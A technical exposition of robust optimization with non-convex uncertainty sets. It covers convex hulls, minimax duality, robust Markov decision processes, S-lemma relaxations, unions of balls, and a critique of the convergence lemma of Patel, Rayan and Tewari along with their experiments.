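If the cost is convex in x, the decision maker can test the hull's decision x̂ after solving the problem. She finds every u in the hull at which the cost of x̂ equals its worst-case value, φ̄(x̂). If all of these points lie in U, x̂ is also the best decision for U. Because x̂ is optimal over the hull, the cost at one or more of these points does not initially fall in any given direction x could move. By convexity, that cost stays at or above φ̄(x̂) however far x moves in that direction. The point belongs to U, so φ is no lower at the new x than at x̂.

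In the modified example, the hull's only worst case for x̂ = 0.8 is u = 0.4, which lies in the gap, so the test fails. A failed test does not prove that x̂ is wrong. In the original Example 2, for example, the hull's worst case at x = 0 is u = 0, which is also in the gap, yet x = 0 is still the best decision.

A change of variables can avoid the loss altogether. Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues describe a technique of Ben-Tal and others from 2015 for costs that are linear in some function h(u). The planner treats ζ = h(u) as the uncertain parameter and takes the hull of the set of possible ζ. In Example 2, let ζ = (u, u²). The cost becomes x² + xζ₁ − ζ₂, which is linear in ζ, so the hull theorem applies. The possible values of ζ form two arcs of a parabola, and their hull is

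{ζ : ζ₂ ≥ ζ₁² and 1 ≤ ζ₂ ≤ 4}.

The gap in U has become the condition ζ₂ ≥ 1, so at x = 0 the largest value of −ζ₂ is −1, which is the true worst case. The method is practical only if the convex hull of the new set has a manageable description, and often it doesn't.

### The minimax theorem and the order of moves

In the min-max problem the planner chooses x first and the adversary replies with u, and in the max-min problem the order is reversed. Replying is never worse than moving first, so the max-min value is never above the min-max value. One version of the minimax theorem guarantees that the two values are equal when the set of decisions and U are both convex, at least one of them is closed and bounded, and f is continuous, convex in x and concave in u.

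Example 2 meets every condition except the convexity of U. Its min-max value is −1. If the adversary moves first, the planner replies with x = −u/2, and the cost is −1.25u². The adversary's best choice is then u = 1 or u = −1, so the max-min value is −1.25. Over the convex hull of U, both values are 0.

When the two values are equal and both players have optimal choices, there is a saddle point, a pair (x*,u*) in which each choice is a best reply to the other. Over the hull, the saddle point is (0,0), but over the true set there is none. If u = 1, the planner's best reply is x = −0.5, and the adversary's best reply to that is u = −1. The planner then moves to x = 0.5, and the adversary returns to u = 1. Methods that adjust x and u in turn, including many gradient methods, search for a saddle point and can't find one here.

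The two values become equal again if the adversary can randomise. If it chooses u = 1 or u = −1 with equal probability, the average cost is x² − 1, which the planner minimises at x = 0. The value is then −1, the same as in the min-max problem. More generally, randomising makes the two values equal whenever U is closed and bounded, the set of decisions is convex, and f is continuous and convex in x.

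This also explains why the hull is harmless for linear costs. When the adversary randomises, the average u is a point in the hull, and a linear cost makes the planner's average cost depend only on that point. In Example 2 the average u under the coin toss is 0, but the cost at u = 0 is x², which is 1 more than the average cost under the coin toss. The hull therefore gives the adversary an option that it can't reproduce by randomising over U.

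Even with linear costs, the convex hull preserves only the min-max value. In Example 1, the buyer who waits sees the prices before she orders, so her problem is max-min. Her worst case is 2 over the discs and 3.21 over the hull. The buyer who orders first has a worst case of 3.21 over both.

### Robust Markov decision processes with non-convex sets

The order of moves has a similar effect in problems with many periods. Grand-Clément analyses this in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026). In each period of a Markov decision process, the planner picks an action and collects a reward, and the system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. In the robust version, these probabilities are uncertain, and the planner maximises the worst-case total reward, discounted by a factor γ per period. Her problem is now max-min,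 with the adversary minimising.

Suppose the uncertainty set is closed and bounded, and the adversary can choose the probabilities out of each state independently of the other states, a property Grand-Clément calls s-rectangularity. Suppose also that the planner uses a stationary policy, meaning that her choice, which may be random, depends only on the current state. Then each stationary policy has the same worst case over the set as over its convex hull, so the best stationary policy is the same for both.

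This is surprising, because the total reward is not generally linear in the probabilities, so the hull theorem doesn't apply directly. Grand-Clément argues that, for a fixed policy, the adversary faces a Markov decision process whose actions are the allowed probabilities. In such a process, randomising between actions never beats the best single action, and the hull adds only randomised choices.

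However, duality can fail. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a starting state, a good state that pays 1 and a bad state that pays nothing. From the starting state, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad state, and the planner doesn't know which is which. Both states lead back to the start. Let p be the probability that the first action leads to the good state and 1−p the probability that the second one does. The uncertainty set is then p ∈ {0,1}, and its hull is the interval [0,1]. For γ = 0.9, the guaranteed total rewards are:

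| Planner's position | p is 0 or 1 | p is anywhere in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stationary policy | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Can use the whole history | 4.29 | 2.37 |
| Learns p before choosing | 4.74 | 2.37 |

The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin every time it is at the start and reaches the good state half the time. A planner who remembers the past tosses the coin only once, because she then knows which action is good and uses it from then on. Over the hull, the adversary can set p = ½, which makes both actions equally good and leaves her nothing to learn. Replacing the set with its hull therefore doesn't change the guarantee if the planner must use a stationary policy, but cuts it by almost half if she can learn.

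For a convex, closed and bounded s-rectangular set, Grand-Clément proves that the max-min and min-max values agree and that some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones. Without convexity, the two values over stationary policies agree exactly when an adversary who moves first does no better with the convex hull than with the original set. In the example, the hull lets this adversary hold the planner to 2.37 instead of 4.74, so the two values differ.

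Convexity is unnecessary if the adversary can choose the probabilities separately for each pair of state and action. It can then pick the worst outcome for every action without knowing the planner's policy, so it does just as well moving first. In the example, it would send both actions to the bad state, and the planner would get nothing in any of the three positions. However, Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, finding the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard even when the set is convex.

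## Which costs and set shapes can be solved exactly

The difficulty of a robust problem depends on the combination of cost and set. A linear cost is easy over a box and a quadratic cost is easy over a ball, but a quadratic cost over a box is hard in general. The table lists the main combinations for a continuous decision x and a cost that is convex in x. "Exact" means an algorithm can compute φ(x) to within any chosen tolerance.

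| Cost as a function of u | Shape of U | Exact? | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Short list of points | Yes | Compare the costs |
| Convex | Polytope with few corners | Yes | Compare the costs at the corners |
| Linear | Ellipsoid | Yes | Closed form, conic quadratic programme |
| Linear | Box | Yes | Closed form, linear programme |
| Linear | Overlap of ellipsoids, polyhedron | Yes | Duality |
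| Concave | Convex | Yes | Duality |
| Quadratic | One ellipsoid | Yes | S-lemma, semidefinite programme |
| Quadratic | Overlap of two ellipsoids | Yes | Special polynomial-time algorithm |
| Quadratic | Box, overlap of many ellipsoids | NP-hard | Safe approximation or branch and bound |
| Quadratic | Ball with separate ellipsoidal holes inside it | Yes | Semidefinite programme |
| Quadratic | Ball with a few round holes, which may overlap | Yes | Enumeration |
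| Sum of products of linear and concave functions | Convex | Yes, but possibly very slow | Branch and bound |

Unions are missing because the planner can look up each piece separately and take the largest result, as the next section describes.

If the cost is convex in u, checking the corners of a polytope is enough to find the worst case, because the polytope is the convex hull of its corners. But a box with 20 uncertain coordinates has 2²⁰ corners, more than a million. If the cost is linear, the worst case can be found without checking them all.

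### Linear costs

Write an ellipsoid as all points c + γΣ^(1/2)v with v in the unit ball. The cost u·x is then c·x plus γ times the inner product of v and Σ^(1/2)x. The adversary makes that product largest by pointing v in the direction of Σ^(1/2)x, so

φ(x) = c·x + γ‖Σ^(1/2)x‖ = c·x + γ√(xᵀΣx).

If c and Σ are the mean and covariance of u, this is the mean cost plus γ standard deviations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that the outer problem becomes a conic quadratic programme, which is a linear programme that may also contain constraints of the form ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ d·x + e. Interior-point methods solve it efficiently.

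For a box, let mᵢ be the centre of the i-th interval and rᵢ its half-width. The adversary moves each price up if xᵢ is positive and down if xᵢ is negative, so

φ(x) = m·x + r₁|x₁| + … + rₙ|xₙ|.

To turn this into a linear programme, the planner replaces each |xᵢ| with a new variable yᵢ and requires yᵢ ≥ xᵢ and yᵢ ≥ −xᵢ.

Both formulas are a centre cost plus a norm of x. Diehl gives the general rule that if U is a unit ball in some norm around a centre, the extra term is the dual norm of x, which is the largest value of v·x over the same ball centred at the origin. For x = (3,4), a disc of radius 1 adds 5, a square with half-width 1 adds 7, and the diamond |v₁| + |v₂| ≤ 1 adds 4.

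When the worst-case cost over an uncertainty set U has no closed form, the worst-case problem still has a dual. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, prove that a robust problem with a linear cost becomes a linear programme if linear inequalities describe U, and a conic quadratic programme if conic quadratic constraints do. The second case includes any intersection of ellipsoids that has interior points. Non-convex sets, such as those defined by neural networks, can make the problem hard even when the cost is linear.

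### Concave costs

For a concave cost over a convex set, the smallest dual bound D(x,λ) equals φ(x), as the first section explained. Take Example 2 over its hull [−2,2], with h(u) = u² − 4 and x = 8. Maximising over u gives

D(8,λ) = 64 + 16/(1+λ) + 4λ.

The bound is 80 with λ = 0 and 76 with λ = 1. The true worst case is also 76, at u = 2.

In this example, the maximum inside D has a formula, but Diehl describes a method that doesn't need one. Because f − λh is concave in u, any point w where its gradient in u is zero is a maximiser. The planner therefore adds w as a variable, requires the gradient to be zero there, and minimises f(x,w) − λh(w) over x, w and λ. She doesn't have to require that w lies in U or that λh(w) = 0, although both hold at the worst case. The condition λh(w) = 0 is difficult for solvers to handle. Without it, any x, w and λ that satisfy the remaining constraints still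 give a valid upper bound, and the minimisation looks for the lowest.

Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues describe another form of the dual, which Ben-Tal and others published in 2015. For any vector v,

f(x,u) = [f(x,u) − v·u] + v·u.

The planner bounds the bracket over all u and the last term over U, then chooses the v with the lowest sum. In the example, v = 4 again gives 64 + 4 + 8 = 76. U now affects the bound only through the largest value of v·u, which is the linear problem she has already solved, so she can replace a box with an ellipsoid without reworking the cost.

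### Quadratic costs over one ellipsoid

Quadratic costs arise even in linear problems. If a factory carries out its decision inexactly and its prices are uncertain, the cost contains products of price errors and production errors. Two-stage problems also have quadratic costs if the planner makes the recourse a linear function of u and the recourse costs depend on u.

Such a cost can curve upwards in u. Consider

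f(x,u) = (u₂ + x)² − 4u₁²

over the unit disc. For x = 0.5, it is the negative of a function that Yang, Anstreicher and Burer (2016), in *Quadratic Programs with Hollows*, minimise over the disc. The worst case is 2.25, at u = (0,1). There is another local peak at (0,−1), where the cost is only 0.25, and an uphill search that starts near the bottom of the disc stops there.

The dual bound finds the right peak because of a result called the S-lemma. Let P and Q be symmetric matrices, with zᵀPz > 0 for at least one vector z. Then

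zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every z with zᵀPz ≥ 0

holds exactly when there is a number λ ≥ 0 for which Q − λP is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. One direction is easy. If such a λ exists, then zᵀQz ≥ λzᵀPz, which is non-negative whenever zᵀPz is. The other direction, which Yakubovich proved in 1971, is surprising, because it needs no convexity.

To use the lemma, let z = (1,u). The condition that u lies in the unit disc is 1 − ‖u‖² ≥ 0, which has the form zᵀPz ≥ 0. The condition that the cost stays below a level s is s − f(x,u) ≥ 0, which has the form zᵀQz ≥ 0. The lemma then states that φ(x) ≤ s exactly if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

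s − f(x,u) ≥ λ(1 − ‖u‖²) for every u, inside the disc or not.

This is the condition D(x,λ) ≤ s, so the best dual bound equals φ(x) even though f is not concave. The same argument applies to an ellipsoid, since a change of variables turns it into a ball.

In the example, the condition holds for λ > 1 if

s ≥ λ + x² + x²/(λ − 1).

For x = 0.5, λ = 2 gives a bound of 2.5, and λ = 1.5 gives 2.25, the true worst case. To choose x at the same time, the planner can write the condition as the requirement that the matrix

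| | | |
|---|---|---|
| s − λ | 0 | x |
| 0 | λ | 1 |
| x | 1 | 1 |

is positive semidefinite. Its entries are linear in s, λ and x. Minimising a linear function under such a condition is a semidefinite programme, which interior-point methods solve in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy. The solution here is x = 0, with a worst-case cost of 1.

More generally, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that the robust problem is a semidefinite programme if the cost is ‖A(u)x‖² plus a term linear in x, and all the cost's coefficients depend linearly on a u from a single ellipsoid.

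### Boxes and overlapping ellipsoids

With several constraints on u, the dual bound can exceed the worst case. Suppose u₁, u₂ and u₃ each lie between −1 and 1, and the cost is the sum of the squared differences between each pair. The cost is convex, so its maximum is at a corner. At most two of the three pairs can have opposite signs, and each contributes 4, so the worst case is 8. The dual has one multiplier for each constraint uᵢ² ≤ 1. The best choice is 3 for each, which gives a bound of 9.

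*Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems* (Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos, 2002) explains that for a convex quadratic cost over a box, deciding whether φ(x) ≤ s is NP-hard even for a single given x, so an efficient exact method should not be expected. It also cites a result that coming within about 5% of the maximum is NP-hard.

Unless P = NP, no semidefinite programme of polynomial size can be exact for every problem in an NP-hard family, but a particular problem may still be easy. With 20 uncertain numbers, a computer can check all of the roughly one million corners. If the cost is a sum of terms that each involve only one coordinate, the adversary can maximise each term separately, even with thousands of coordinates. Branch and bound can also finish quickly on many instances, but the planner can't count on that.

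The number of constraints also matters. A box in n dimensions is the overlap of n strips, so it has more constraints as n grows. Bienstock (2014), in *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any quadratic cost over the overlap of two ellipsoids. According to *A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust Region Subproblem* (2016), problems with any fixed number of quadratic constraints can also be solved in polynomial time if one constraint is strictly convex.

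For boxes and larger overlaps, Ben-Tal and colleagues keep the dual bound and measure how far off it can be. Their semidefinite programme has one multiplier per ellipsoid, or one per coordinate for a box. If it accepts a decision x at cost level s, then φ(x) ≤ s. If it rejects x, the true φ(x) may still be below s, but the decision has little room to spare. Enlarging U around its centre by a factor ρ would bring in a u that costs at least s. For a box, ρ is at most π/2, or about 1.57. For an overlap of ellipsoids with a common centre, it is at most

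√(2 ln(6R)),

where R is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that define the ellipsoids. This grows very slowly. It is about 3.6 for R = 100 and 4.7 for R = 10,000. The results are for costs that are convex in u. For other quadratic costs, the bound in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's survey is 2 ln(6R), the square of this one.

The factor applies to the size of the set, not to the cost. In the example with three numbers, enlarging the box by a factor ρ multiplies the worst-case cost by ρ², so the bound of 9 corresponds to a box only 6% larger. The theorem alone would allow a bound of almost 20.

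Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that such a factor is acceptable because planners rarely know the right size of U more precisely than that. The argument is weaker for a set with calibrated coverage, because the data determine its size, and a box 57% wider in every direction may cover far more than the 95% the planner asked for.

### Safe and unsafe approximations

The bound of 9 overstates the worst case but is still a certified upper bound. An approximation that never understates the worst case is called safe. An inner approximation, such as a sample of points from U, can understate it, so it does not give this guarantee.

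Take the cost u₁² + u₂ over the unit disc. Its worst case is 1.25, where u₂ = ½. Four ways of estimating it give:

| Method | Estimate | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual bound with the best λ | 1.25 | Yes, and exact |
| Linear approximation plus a curvature allowance | 2 | Yes |
| Linear approximation alone | 1 | No |
| Largest cost at (±1,0) and (0,±1) | 1 | No |

The linear approximation, which Diehl also presents, is the cost at the centre plus the norm of the gradient there. The curvature allowance is L/2, where L is an upper bound on the second derivative in every direction; here L = 2. If the cost is concave in u, L = 0 is a valid bound, and the linear approximation is safe without an allowance. If the planner sets L = 0 only because she doesn't know the curvature, she loses the guarantee.

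Houska and Diehl proved in 2013 that, for smooth cost functions over a ball, the dual bound is never looser than the linear bound with the same L. The dual bound takes more computation because it adds a copy of u and a multiplier for every uncertain constraint.

A planner can also use both kinds of approximation to bound min φ(x). Minimizing the worst-case cost over x gives an upper bound under a safe approximation and a lower bound under an inner one. If the two bounds are close, the safe decision is nearly optimal.

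### Balls with holes

Now let U be a ball with holes, and let the cost be quadratic. If the cost curves upwards in some direction, holes strictly inside the ball don't change the worst-case cost. The cost is convex along any line in that direction, so from any point the adversary can move one way or the other along the line to the edge of the ball without lowering the cost. Some worst case therefore lies on the edge, which the holes don't touch. *A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust Region Subproblem* concentrates on costs of this kind, and its result doesn't require the holes to be ellipsoids or to be separate from one another.

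A concave cost may peak inside a hole. Yang and colleagues consider non-overlapping ellipsoidal holes inside the outer set. They prove that if a semidefinite relaxation is exact for the set without holes, adding one linear constraint per hole makes it exact for the set with holes. Each constraint adds one multiplier to the dual.

The proof depends on where the cost peaks. If the peak lies outside the holes, removing them doesn't change the worst case. Otherwise it lies in exactly one hole. Any line segment from a point of U to the peak crosses the surface of that hole, and because the cost is concave, it is at least as high at the crossing as at the starting point. The worst case is therefore on the surface, which belongs to U because the holes don't overlap. Finding it is a quadratic problem with a single quadratic constraint, for which the relaxation is exact.

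Example 2 fits this theorem, because its two intervals are the "ball" [−2,2] with the hole (−1,1) removed. Let λ be the multiplier for u² ≤ 4 and μ the multiplier for u² ≥ 1. At x = 1, λ = 0 and μ = 0.5 give the bound

max over u of 1 + u − u² + 0.5(u² − 1) = 1,

which is the true worst case. Without μ, the bound is 1.25, the worst case over the hull. Minimising over x, λ and μ together gives x = 0 and a cost of −1, as in the previous section.

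Both conditions on the holes are necessary. Yang and colleagues return to the unit disc and the cost (u₂ + 0.5)² − 4u₁², and cut out the ellipse 2u₁² + (u₂ − 0.4)² < 0.9. The ellipse crosses the edge of the disc and removes the old worst case at (0,1). The new worst case is 0.25, at (0,−1), where the uphill search got stuck earlier, but the relaxation gives 1.575. In their second counterexample, two round holes overlap inside a disc of radius 2. The true worst case is −1.21, and the relaxation gives −0.86. Both relaxations are still safe but no longer exact.

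A different method can solve the second of these problems exactly. Bienstock and Michalka (2013), in *Polynomial Solvability of Variants of the Trust-Region Subproblem*, study a quadratic cost over points that lie inside some balls, outside others and within a polyhedron. The excluded balls may overlap or cross the edge of the set. The general problem is NP-hard, but for a fixed number of balls their algorithm runs in polynomial time, as long as the polyhedron doesn't have too many faces inside the balls that must contain the points.

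The algorithm tries different sets of constraints that might hold with equality at the worst case and solves a smaller problem for each. This works because spheres that intersect meet in a lower-dimensional sphere, so several equalities reduce to one. The algorithm produces a list of candidate points, and the one with the highest cost is the worst case. It computes φ(x) for one x at a time and doesn't give a formula the planner can minimise over x, so she would have to use it as the worst-case solver inside a method that adds scenarios one by one.

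### Costs that are neither convex nor concave

The exact method that Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues proposed in 2024 covers a much wider class of costs, but it requires a convex U. The cost must be a sum of terms, each the product of a linear function of u and a function that is concave in u and convex in x. If a term's concave function is not linear, its linear factor must be non-negative.

Convex costs also fit once rewritten. For example, v² is the maximum of 2wv − w² over all real numbers w. If v depends linearly on u, the adversary can choose w as well as u, and the square becomes a product of two of the adversary's choices.

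The method keeps a list of scenarios, finds the best decision for that list, and then looks for a worse scenario. The hard step is finding the worst case for a fixed x, which it does by branch and bound:

1. Replace every product uᵢuⱼ with a new variable Wᵢⱼ. The cost becomes concave in u and W together.
2. Multiply pairs of the constraints that define U to obtain constraints on W. For u between 0 and 1, multiplying u ≥ 0 by 1 − u ≥ 0 gives u − u² ≥ 0, which becomes W ≤ u. For the cost u² − u, this constraint alone gives the correct worst case, 0.
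3. Solve the resulting convex problem for an upper bound on the worst case, and run a local search for a lower bound.
4. If the bounds differ, cut U in two with a plane and repeat on the part with the highest upper bound.

The whole method provably converges to the global optimum if U and the set of decisions are bounded and the cost doesn't change arbitrarily fast with x.

The reported times are averages over ten random instances of each size, on ordinary computers. The easiest test was a geometric programme with 100 decision variables and 50 uncertain constraints. Going from 10 to 30 uncertain numbers raised the time from 19 to 54 seconds. The hardest test combined uncertain coefficients with errors in carrying out the decision, and so included products of the two. It took about 2.5 seconds with 10 decision variables, 16 minutes with 30, 87 minutes with 40, and more than 10,000 seconds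 with 50. The increase came from the dimension of u. In a separate run with a different set shape, raising the number of uncertain coefficients from 10 to 40 increased the time from about 10 seconds to about 5,000, while raising the number of constraints from 10 to 40 increased it only to about 50 seconds.

The remaining test was a two-stage problem in which stores stock up, learn demand and then ship goods to each other. The method solved it for 17 stores in about 50 minutes and needed more than an hour for 18. Linear decision rules, which force the shipments to be linear functions of demand, gave a worst-case cost 20% higher than the optimum for 5 stores and 52% higher for 17. The tests did not include column-and-constraint generation, an established exact method for linear two-stage problems of this kind.

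### Yes-or-no decisions and regret

The route example in the first section showed that yes-or-no choices can make the outer problem hard with only two scenarios. In *Min-Max Regret Problems with Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets*, Chassein and Goerigk (2016) consider a planner who may pick any subset of n items, each with an uncertain cost that can be negative. They cite a result that finding the subset that minimises the larger of its total costs under two scenarios is NP-hard.

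Minimising the worst-case regret is also NP-hard. Suppose the item costs are either a₁, …, aₙ or −a₁, …, −aₙ, with all aᵢ positive. In the first scenario, the best choice in hindsight is to pick nothing, so the regret is the total of the items picked. In the second, the best choice is to pick everything, so the regret is the total of the items left out. The worst-case regret is the larger of these totals, so it can be as low as half the overall total only if the numbers aᵢ split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

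With ellipsoids, finding the best choice and computing its regret can differ in difficulty:

| Set of item costs | Compute the worst-case regret of a given choice | Find the choice with the lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | Easy | NP-hard |
| Box | Easy | Easy |
| Ellipsoid with axes parallel to the coordinate axes | NP-hard | Easy |
| Any ellipsoid | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For an ellipsoid with axes parallel to the coordinate axes, it is optimal to pick exactly the items whose cost at the centre is negative. This follows from symmetry, because reflecting any cost vector in the set about the centre in any coordinate gives another vector in the set. The planner can therefore have a provably optimal decision even when she cannot compute its maximum regret.

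Chassein and Goerigk prove hardness for tilted ellipsoids by using an extremely thin one, the line segment between the two scenarios above. Regret is convex in the costs, so it is largest at one end of the segment, and the problem is as hard as it was with two scenarios. The same argument applies to ordinary worst-case cost, which is linear in u. Minimising worst-case cost over an ellipsoid is therefore NP-hard in general when decisions are yes-or-no, even though c·x + γ√(xᵀΣx) gives the worst case of each choice. For shortest paths, both regret problems are hard even if the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the coordinate axes.

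## Solving over a union of balls, ellipsoids or boxes

When U is a union of simple pieces, the planner can solve the inner problem on each piece and keep the largest result. For U = U₁ ∪ … ∪ U_K, let φₖ(x) be the worst-case cost over Uₖ alone. Then

φ(x) = the largest of φ₁(x), …, φ_K(x).

The worst u in U lies in at least one piece, so φ(x) can't exceed the largest φₖ(x). Every piece lies inside U, so no φₖ(x) can exceed φ(x). Neither the cost nor the pieces need to be convex.

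The outer problem is then to minimise s subject to φₖ(x) ≤ s for k = 1, …, K. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017) point out in *Learning-based Robust Optimization* that the number of constraints grows only in proportion to K. Each constraint has an exact form that depends on the shape of its piece. With a linear cost, K ellipsoids give K conic quadratic constraints and K boxes give K groups of linear constraints. With a quadratic cost, K ellipsoids give K semidefinite constraints, each with its own multiplier.

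In Example 2, for |x| ≤ 2, the worst case is x² − x − 1 over the left interval and x² + x − 1 over the right one. The larger of the two is x² + |x| − 1, the same φ(x) as before. For linear costs, the K constraints give the same answer as the hull without describing the hull's boundary.

### Example 1 solved

The buyer orders a fraction t from one supplier and 1−t from the other. The price discs have radius 1 and centres (4,1) and (1,4). Write n(t) = √(t² + (1−t)²) for the length of the vector x = (t, 1−t). The two worst cases are

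φ₁ = 1 + 3t + n(t) and φ₂ = 4 − 3t + n(t).

The table compares their maximum with the worst cases over two convex sets that enclose both discs.

| Set | Worst-case cost of t | Best t | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 2.5 + 3·\|t − ½\| + n(t) | 0.5 | 3.207 |
| Smallest enclosing disc | 2.5 + 3.121·n(t) | 0.5 | 4.707 |
| Enclosing box | 5 | any | 5 |

Both |t − ½| and n(t) are smallest at t = ½, so an even split is optimal. The enclosing disc gives the same decision but overstates its worst case by 1.5. The box contains the point (5,5), so every split has the same worst case over the box. A buyer who relied on the box might order everything from one supplier and face a true worst case of 5.

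The term n(t) appears in both φ₁ and φ₂ because the discs have the same radius. For any linear cost u·x and K balls of radius q with centres c₁, …, c_K,

φ(x) = (the largest of c₁·x, …, c_K·x) + q‖x‖.

The planner therefore compares the costs at K centres and adds one safety term. The outer problem has K linear constraints and a single norm, and a conic solver can solve it directly.

### The algorithm of Patel, Rayan and Tewari

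Patel and colleagues instead use gradient steps, which also work for nonlinear costs. For a new context, their method runs as follows.

1. Draw K samples from the generative model. These are the centres of the balls.
2. Give every ball the radius q from conformal calibration.
3. Start from a random allowed decision x.
4. In each ball, find the u with the highest cost for the current x. Keep the costliest of these K points and call it u*.
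5. Hold u* fixed and move x a small step in the direction that lowers f(x,u*) fastest. If the new x breaks a constraint, replace it with the nearest allowed decision.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a set number of times, T.

Step 5 treats u* as fixed, although the worst case changes with x. Danskin's theorem justifies this if U is closed and bounded, f and its gradient in x are continuous, and u* is the only worst case at x. The gradient of φ at x then equals the gradient of f(x,u*) in x with u* held fixed.

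If several points tie for the worst case, φ can have a kink at x and no gradient there. For costs convex in x, the step still makes sense. Let g be the gradient of f(x,u*) in x. For any other decision y,

φ(y) ≥ f(y,u*) ≥ f(x,u*) + g·(y − x) = φ(x) + g·(y − x).

The first inequality holds because u* is in U, and the second because f is convex in x. The final equality requires u* to be a true worst case. If the solver returns a point whose cost is δ too low, the right-hand side drops by δ, and the final decision can be worse by up to δ.

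In Example 1, with t as the decision, the gradient is u₁ − u₂. Suppose we start at t = 1 with a step size of 0.05. The worst prices are (5,1), so t moves to 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. The next steps give 0.61 and then 0.45, where the worst prices come from the other disc and the next step raises t back to 0.61. After that, t keeps crossing ½, where φ has its kink, and eventually oscillates between about 0.42 and 0.58. The worst case at either end is about 3.46, compared with the optimum of 3.207. However, the average of the decisions visited approaches ½.

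### The convergence lemma and a gap in its proof

The lemma of Patel and colleagues is about that average. Let d be the distance from the starting decision to the best one, L a bound on how fast the cost can change, and ε the error the planner accepts. The standard theorem for projected gradient descent prescribes

T = L²d²/ε² steps of size d/(L√T),

after which the average decision has a worst-case cost within ε of the lowest possible. The lemma assumes that f is convex in x, concave in u and L-Lipschitz in u.

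This last assumption is the wrong one for the proof in the appendix, which applies the standard theorem to φ. That theorem requires a bound on how fast φ changes with the decision x. The proof takes this bound to hold "by assumption", but the only assumption concerns changes in u.

The lemma is false as stated. Let x lie between 0 and 2, and let the cost be 150·|x − 1| + u, which is convex in x, linear in u and 1-Lipschitz in u. Starting from x = 2 with ε = 0.01, the lemma prescribes 10,000 steps of size 0.01. Each step moves x by 150 × 0.01 = 1.5, so x alternates between 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, and its worst-case cost is 37.5 above the optimum, while the lemma's bound is 0.01.

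The fix is to let L bound how fast the cost changes with x, for every u in U. Such a bound exists whenever the allowed decisions and U are bounded and the gradient of the cost in x is continuous. In the example, L becomes 150 and the formula gives 225 million steps. In Example 1, with t as the decision, L rises from 1 to about 4.4, the largest price difference in U. This increase multiplies the number of steps by about 19.

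The proof has three smaller problems, all of them easy to fix.

- The printed formula for T contains d where the standard result has d². For a start more than a distance of 1 from the optimum, it prescribes too few steps.
- The theorem in the appendix requires φ to be differentiable, but φ usually has kinks where two balls tie. The version of the theorem for convex functions with kinks gives the same bound.
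- The algorithm returns the last decision, while the lemma bounds the average. The planner can return the average instead, or the visited decision with the lowest φ, which step 4 has already computed. The standard proof covers both.

Concavity of the cost in u matters only in step 4, where it makes the search inside each ball a convex problem. A quadratic cost that curves upwards in u also works, because the S-lemma gives its exact maximum over a ball. With a general non-concave cost, the search may stop at a local maximum, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

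### How many balls

A larger K makes each step slower, but Patel and colleagues argue that it doesn't increase the number of steps, since a maximum of functions that change at a rate of at most L also changes at a rate of at most L. This doesn't always hold with the corrected L. For a linear cost, L is the largest ‖u‖ in U, and an extra sample far from the others can raise it.

The estimated volume, which they use to choose K, stopped falling at about K = 10 in most of their tests. But volume is a poor measure when the cost is linear. For instance, adding a third disc of radius 1 at (2.5, 2.5) to Example 1 increases the area of U by half, since it overlaps neither of the others. Yet no decision's worst case changes, because the new disc lies inside the convex hull of the other two.

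Chen and colleagues tested polytopes trained for small volume and found that, as with the union of balls, a smaller set did not consistently give a lower worst-case cost. A planner can instead choose K by comparing the average worst-case cost on separate data, as Zhao and colleagues do when choosing a score.

### The experiments of 2023

Patel and colleagues first tested the method on a fractional knapsack problem. The planner fills a limited budget with fractions x of items whose values u are uncertain, and the cost is −u·x. The values came from six benchmark distributions, some with awkward shapes such as a pair of crescents. The generative model was a normalizing flow.

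They compared the union with four convex sets: a box and an ellipsoid, each in a version that ignores the context and a version that uses it. Coverage on 1,000 test points was between 93% and 96% for all five sets, against a target of 95%. They computed the robust objective, min φ(x), on only 10 test points per task. The table shows the averages, where lower is better and 0 means the planner buys nothing.

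| Task | Best of the four convex sets | Union of balls | Values known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, uniform prior | −0.27 | −0.43 | −4.48 |
| Gaussian mixture | −7.38 | −7.77 | −11.66 |
| Bernoulli regression | −0.18 | −0.18 | −3.53 |
| Predators and prey | −0.52 | −0.68 | −1.88 |
| Epidemic | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Two moons | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.38 |

The union was at least as good in every task. The gains were clearest in the epidemic and two-moons tasks, where they were large compared with the spread across test points. In the Gaussian mixture task the gain was 0.39 and the standard deviation was almost 1.9, so ten test points are weak evidence of an improvement. Patel and colleagues explain that the distributions in the two Gaussian tasks and the Bernoulli task are roughly ellipsoidal, so an ellipsoid already fits them well.

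The second test routes traffic across Manhattan, on a network of 4,584 junctions and 9,867 road segments. A diffusion model forecasts rain from radar images, and rain raises the travel cost of each segment. The decision is the share of traffic to send along each segment.

| Set | Coverage (128 points) | Robust objective (10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Box, no context | 94% | 7,863 |
| Box, with context | 93% | 34,559 |
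| Ellipsoid, no context | 94% | 7,039 |
| Ellipsoid, with context | 92% | 8,808 |
| Union of balls | 94% | 4,171 |

The union's worst-case cost is 41% below that of the best ellipsoid, a much larger gain than in most of the knapsack tasks. The union's worst-case cost is still about 14 times the average cost of the best route when travel costs are known, which is 299.5. Each worst case is taken over the method's own set, so it does not measure the travel costs that drivers would have faced.

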